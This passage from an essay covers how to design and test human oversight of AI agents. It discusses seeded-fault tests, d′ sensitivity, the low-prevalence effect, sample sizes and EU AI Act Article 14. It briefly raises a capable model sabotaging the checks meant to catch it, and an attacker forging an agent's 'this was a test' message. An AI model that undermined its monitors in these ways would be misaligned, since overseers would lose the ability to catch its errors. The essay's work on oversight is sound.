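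Expertise also seems to matter for judging an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the results, so they finished less of the test. Anthropic found that people with expertise in the subject recovered more easily from errors in Claude Code sessions.

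The trial shows that delegating can stop people from learning something new, but not that an experienced engineer loses what she already knows. None of these studies followed overseers for months to see whether they caught fewer errors, and *AutoAnalysis* says its results don't cover long-term effects on skill.

However, the unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters rose from 75.1% of sentences in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Weaker raters may have dropped out in between, but practice is a likely reason, because the raters researched each sentence themselves. Overseers may keep their skills if their job includes some of the underlying work, and lose them if they only press "Allow". Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is too general, although it fits how many people now use agents.

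They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for its user to evaluate, while an agent acts during the run and needs someone to follow it. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they could still adapt.

### Practice, friction and a job worth doing

Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include deliberate friction at important moments, such as a software prompt that reads, "What evidence would change your mind?" They also recommend breaks, sharing long tasks between people, rotating people between jobs, and having everyone regularly do the task without AI. They drew these ideas from research in other fields and didn't test them on people who oversee agents.

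A firm can calculate what unaided work costs. If doing a clean-up by hand takes two hours longer than supervising the agent, doing every tenth one by hand adds an average of 12 minutes per clean-up, or $24 at $120 an hour. The engineer would learn how the firm uses its databases, and might come across finance-report in the log. If the agent makes its own list separately, she can also compare it with hers.

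An overseer also has to want to do the job well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers. Most began by trying to regrade every test, which they couldn't finish and found frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. They were more satisfied when they looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly.

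The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from the results and an existing theory of good work.

| Aspect of good work | Design considerations | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise; statistics showing the effect of a correction |
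| Autonomy | Choice of timing; choice of method | Saving a test for later; sorting and grouping tests |
| Relationships | Contact with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for odd answers; encouraging comments for students; a chatbot |
| Tolerable demands | A manageable load; no conflict between roles | Overall statistics; asking the AI to regrade instead of doing it oneself |

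Some participants removed the "accept" button for individual tests because it tempted them to regrade each one, though they kept a way to change a grade. This design suits work that people can correct later, but a permanent deletion still needs explicit approval.

Faas and colleagues warn that the considerations can conflict. A friendly chatbot might make the work less lonely but also make people trust the AI too much. Their study recorded what participants wanted but didn't count the errors they caught. Participants also disliked regrading, but overseers need practice to stay skilled. A reasonable compromise is to have people grade a small sample of tests before they see the AI's marks, and let them choose which of the others to inspect.

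### When the checker is better than the person

On some tasks, an automatic checker does better than a human overseer. Jain and colleagues' model outperformed their raters, and Anthropic's permission classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the professional testers did. The 2024 meta-analysis found the largest losses from pairing people with AI where the AI was better alone. In such cases, giving a person the final say on every item is likely to let more errors through.

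Jain and colleagues still see reasons to keep people involved. People may do better on particular cases even when the model does better on average, and they may resist attacks that exploit a model's weaknesses. A capable model could also sabotage the checking, so someone needs a way to monitor it that doesn't rely on its own reports. The first reason will weaken as models improve. A longer-lasting reason is that people are the authority on what they want, and what they want changes.

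Instead of checking every item, the person then decides what the checker should enforce, answers questions about goals and inspects samples of its verdicts. The engineer would set the limit for "unused" and ask finance whether it still needs the quarterly report, while software compares each deletion with her rule. Anthropic's analysts mostly followed a coin flip on decisions like setting this limit, so the interface should ask for her limit before the agent suggests one.

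## Testing whether overseers catch errors

To learn whether the engineer would save test-billing with any of these interfaces, a firm has to watch people use them. Errors from ordinary work are a poor basis for the test because nobody knows how many went unnoticed, and approval rates don't show how many of the approved actions were wrong. Testers can instead plant errors on purpose, called seeded faults. They then know what the overseer should have stopped and can calculate her catch rate. They also need her false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions or correct results she rejects.

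### A test with planted errors

1. List the faults that would do the most damage. For the clean-up, these include deleting a database that somebody uses, acting outside the test account, and reporting a check that never ran.
2. Make sure that people could find each fault. Someone who knows the answer should be able to point to the evidence in the interface, and several experts should agree that it is a fault.
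3. Plant the faults in recordings of real runs. If testers change one action, they also have to change whatever follows from it, such as the agent's stated reason and its final report. Otherwise the contradiction gives the fault away.
4. Keep faults rare and place them at random. If they always come late, testers can't separate the effect of a fault from the effect of fatigue.
5. Tell overseers that they are in a study, but not which behaviour it measures. People who know that they are looking for planted errors will look harder than usual.
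6. Record catches, false alarms and the reason for each refusal. An engineer who refuses to delete test-billing because the prompt annoyed her hasn't noticed the finance team.
7. Compare designs on the same faults, assign people to designs at random, and show nobody the same fault twice.

Testers also need to find out why an overseer missed an error. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over one's own state (which fatigue reduces), and the intention to do the job properly. A short interview after the session can show which condition was missing. Better evidence on the screen would help an engineer who lacked knowledge, but not one who was exhausted.

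### Better judgement or more objections

An overseer can raise her catch rate simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to object from the ability to tell faults from harmless actions. It assumes that every action strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that she objects when the suspicion passes some threshold. Faulty actions seem more suspicious on average, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

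d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faults and rejects 10% of harmless actions. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Another catches 40% and rejects 2%, so his d′ is −0.25 − (−2.05), or about 1.8. He catches half as many faults, but he is nearly as good at telling faults from harmless actions. If he lowered his threshold until he also rejected 10% of harmless actions, he would catch about 70% of faults, according to the formula. So 30 of the 40 percentage points between them come from his higher threshold.

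His strictness may still be a mistake. If each false alarm costs $5, her extra false alarms cost about 40 cents per action, and her extra catches save 40% of the expected loss. Her threshold is therefore better when the expected loss per action exceeds about $1.

Catch rates alone don't show whether overseers miss dangerous commands because they fail to recognize them or because they are reluctant to object. Separating the two also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless commands they refuse. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% as testers saw more prompts, but Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for them. If they refused 3% of harmless commands at first and 0.5% later, their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, stayed at about 0.9, and they had only become more reluctant to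 object. But they had become much worse at recognizing danger if they refused 3% throughout, because their d′ would then have dropped from 0.9 to 0.2.

The approval-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues recorded both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The d′ calculated from the group totals, which measures how well people tell errors from correct actions, was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the fullest prompt. Greater readiness to object would alone have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 57%, but the rate reached 76%. Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect better judgement.

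### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for targets. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study that inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening and 12% of the same cancers in the single session, where half the cases had cancer.

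According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, making targets rarer mostly makes people more reluctant to report one, so false alarms usually fall as misses rise. People also stop searching sooner. A test in which half the actions are faulty, like the one by Hossain and colleagues, will therefore tend to overstate the catch rate in ordinary work, where faults are rarer.

How rare each kind of fault is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who often corrects misspelt labels may still miss the one deletion in a thousand that would destroy another team's data.

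### False threats in baggage screening

Many countries require airports to test screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the US system, in which a screener whose monthly results fall below a standard has to take remedial training.

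Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a system early may differ in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

In one of their own experiments, 81 students looked for a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and only 20% of displays contained either target. When the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets to the 150 ordinary ones, the students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.7%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that the researchers planted most often. It rose by three points for the other letter, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted.

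It's unclear whether planted targets make people better at finding threats or just more willing to report them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* explains that such bursts lead people to expect more targets later. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their participants made too few to calculate d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each image.

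Some features of baggage screening also apply to overseeing agents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes tasks with fleeting signals from screening, where an image stays in view until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays in view until the overseer answers it, but an agent's log keeps scrolling.

I would not expect the alerting effect to carry over fully, though.

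A gun has a recognizable shape, but the deletion of test-billing looks like a legitimate one until the engineer considers who reads the database. Planted deletions might train her to check the last reader without making her more attentive to an email's recipient. The planted letters also doubled the share of displays with a target, from 20% to 40%. At that rate, an engineer would spend much of her day refusing planted deletions, and she might start to dismiss a real danger as another test. For agents, measuring the catch rate is a better reason to plant faults than increasing alertness. The firm should check any gain in alertness with faults of a kind it hasn't planted before.

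### Planting faults in live work

Tests in live work capture real workloads and stakes, but they must not cause the harm they measure. The software can avoid this by changing only the text of the prompt, as in Anthropic's study. It holds the agent's real action while it shows the overseer the altered prompt, then discards the answer.

The software should reveal that it was a test as soon as the overseer answers. Otherwise she might start restoring a database that nobody deleted. If she chooses to ask finance, the software should count that as a catch and reveal the test before her message goes out. When testing review of a finished report, testers should plant the fault in a copy that only the reviewer can see, so that nobody else acts on it. They should also suspend tests during incidents. The agent must not be able to write the "this was a test" message, or an attacker could use it to pass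 off a real deletion as a test.

To be fair to staff, an organisation must tell them about the programme, including who sees the results, even if it doesn't tell them when a test will come. Knowing about the tests may make staff more alert, so the measured rate applies only while the programme continues. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study wanted a clear understanding of their responsibilities. Overseers also need this before anyone can fairly count the errors they miss.

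The results should be used to judge the interface, not to rank people, because an engineer who catches four of five faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from 38% to 96%.

### How many faults a test needs

That range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The same method gives these results:

| Faults caught | Observed catch rate | Compatible true rates |
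|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| 143 of 1,053 (Anthropic's testers) | 13.6% | 11.6% to 15.8% |

If overseers catch all 20 faults in a test, their true catch rate could still be 84%. A firm therefore needs to test with more than 20 faults to find out whether its overseers catch nine in ten.

Comparing two designs takes more faults than testing one. If the true catch rates are 60% and 80%, the firm needs about 82 faults per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 294 per design if the rates are 70% and 80%, and about 1,094 if they are 75% and 80%.

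These numbers assume that the answers are independent, but a careless person tends to miss several faults. If 20 people see five faults each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 100 answers give about as much information as 56 independent ones. For the same number of answers, testing many people on one fault each gives more information than testing a few people on several.

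Keeping faults rare makes the test expensive. If one prompt in 100 contains a fault, a test with 82 faults needs 8,200 prompts. At 30 seconds per prompt and $120 per hour of reviewer time, testing each design costs $8,200. A firm can reasonably start with a small test to find glaring failures, such as a design where people catch only 2 of 20 faults, and save the large test for designs used to oversee permanent actions.

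### Satisfaction, speed and confidence

Other measures are much easier to collect, because every prompt yields a reaction time and every user can fill in a questionnaire. But it is also easy to improve these measures by making oversight worse. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will have the fastest reaction times, and she may be satisfied with an interface that lets her work this way.

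In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the more satisfied group accepted more faulty recommendations. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers became more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Neither time nor satisfaction can replace the catch rate as a measure. Results should still include how long reviewers took to achieve a given catch rate, and satisfaction matters because people switch off safeguards they dislike.

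### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A system that cleans up test databases would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to build them with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively, and lists what overseers must be able to do.

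*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests on people. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass them. Tests are expensive, and their results may not apply in other settings. The table applies this comparison to Article 14.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a checklist might record | What a test could measure |
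|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | She received training | Her catch and false alarm rates |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She received a warning about it | How many more faults she accepts when the agent recommends them |
| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains it | Whether she can state what an action will affect |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The interface has a "reject" button | Whether the rejected action stays rejected, and whether undo works |
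| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The interface has a stop button | How long the last action runs, and what it leaves behind |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with testing, for example by testing people where a checklist gives no clear answer. I would always test people when the action is permanent, because an interface could get a "yes" on every checklist question in the table even if its users catch no errors.

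Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat the clause as a duty to print a notice, and argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. Evidence from visual search supports their concern about notices. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that people have little voluntary control over how they search for rare things, so telling themselves that the task is important isn't enough.

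Laux and Ruschemeier also note that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, which usually takes many observations to establish. They expect courts to rely on expert testimony because re-enacting the decisions would cost too much. A firm that already plants faults would have some of those observations on file. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection, since a provider could satisfy the clause by making people distrust everything. The catch rate would then rise with no gain in d′, and some of the harm would fall on the people whose correct results the overseer rejected.

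Article 14 does not yet apply. It was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the main group of high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the National Law Review. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

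The technical standard that would specify these duties is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the European text, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. DIN lists 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. If the testing clause stays in the final version, a printed warning alone is unlikely to satisfy the standard.

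### An acceptance checklist

Suppose the firm tests its clean-up interface on 40 engineers. Each engineer oversees seven recorded clean-ups of three deletions each. One of these 21 deletions is a seeded fault, a rate close to the 5% error rate assumed earlier for real deletions. The engineers stop 31 of the 40 faults and refuse 48 of the 800 harmless deletions, which gives a d′ of about 2.3.

The firm also has to decide beforehand what catch rate it needs. Each unchecked deletion has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $500. If the firm will accept no more than $100 per deletion, overseers have to catch at least 80% of wrong deletions.

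| Question | Result for the clean-up | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the faults cover the worst losses, and could an overseer find them? | Each deletes a database in use, and the prompt names its last reader | Yes |
| Were the faults rare and unexpected? | One in 21 deletions, at a random point | Yes |
| Is the low end of the interval above the catch rate the firm needs? | The interval is 62% to 88%, and the firm needs 80% | **No** |
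| Can the firm afford the false alarms? | 6% of harmless deletions, about 30 cents per prompt | Yes |
| Does the stop button work from a phone while the laptop is offline? | The last command ended after two seconds, and the status was correct | Yes |
| Does undo restore everything? | The data came back, but finance's permission to read it didn't | **No** |
| Will the firm repeat the test after a major change? | It has scheduled a test for each new model | Yes |

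The firm could redesign the prompt and test it on more engineers, but repairing undo is probably cheaper. With a working 100-day hold, a wrong deletion would cost about $200, so the expected loss would be $10 per deletion even if overseers caught nothing. Before the agent deletes anything real, the firm should make undo restore access permissions too, then test it by deleting a copy of test-billing, restoring the copy, and having someone in finance run the quarterly report on it.
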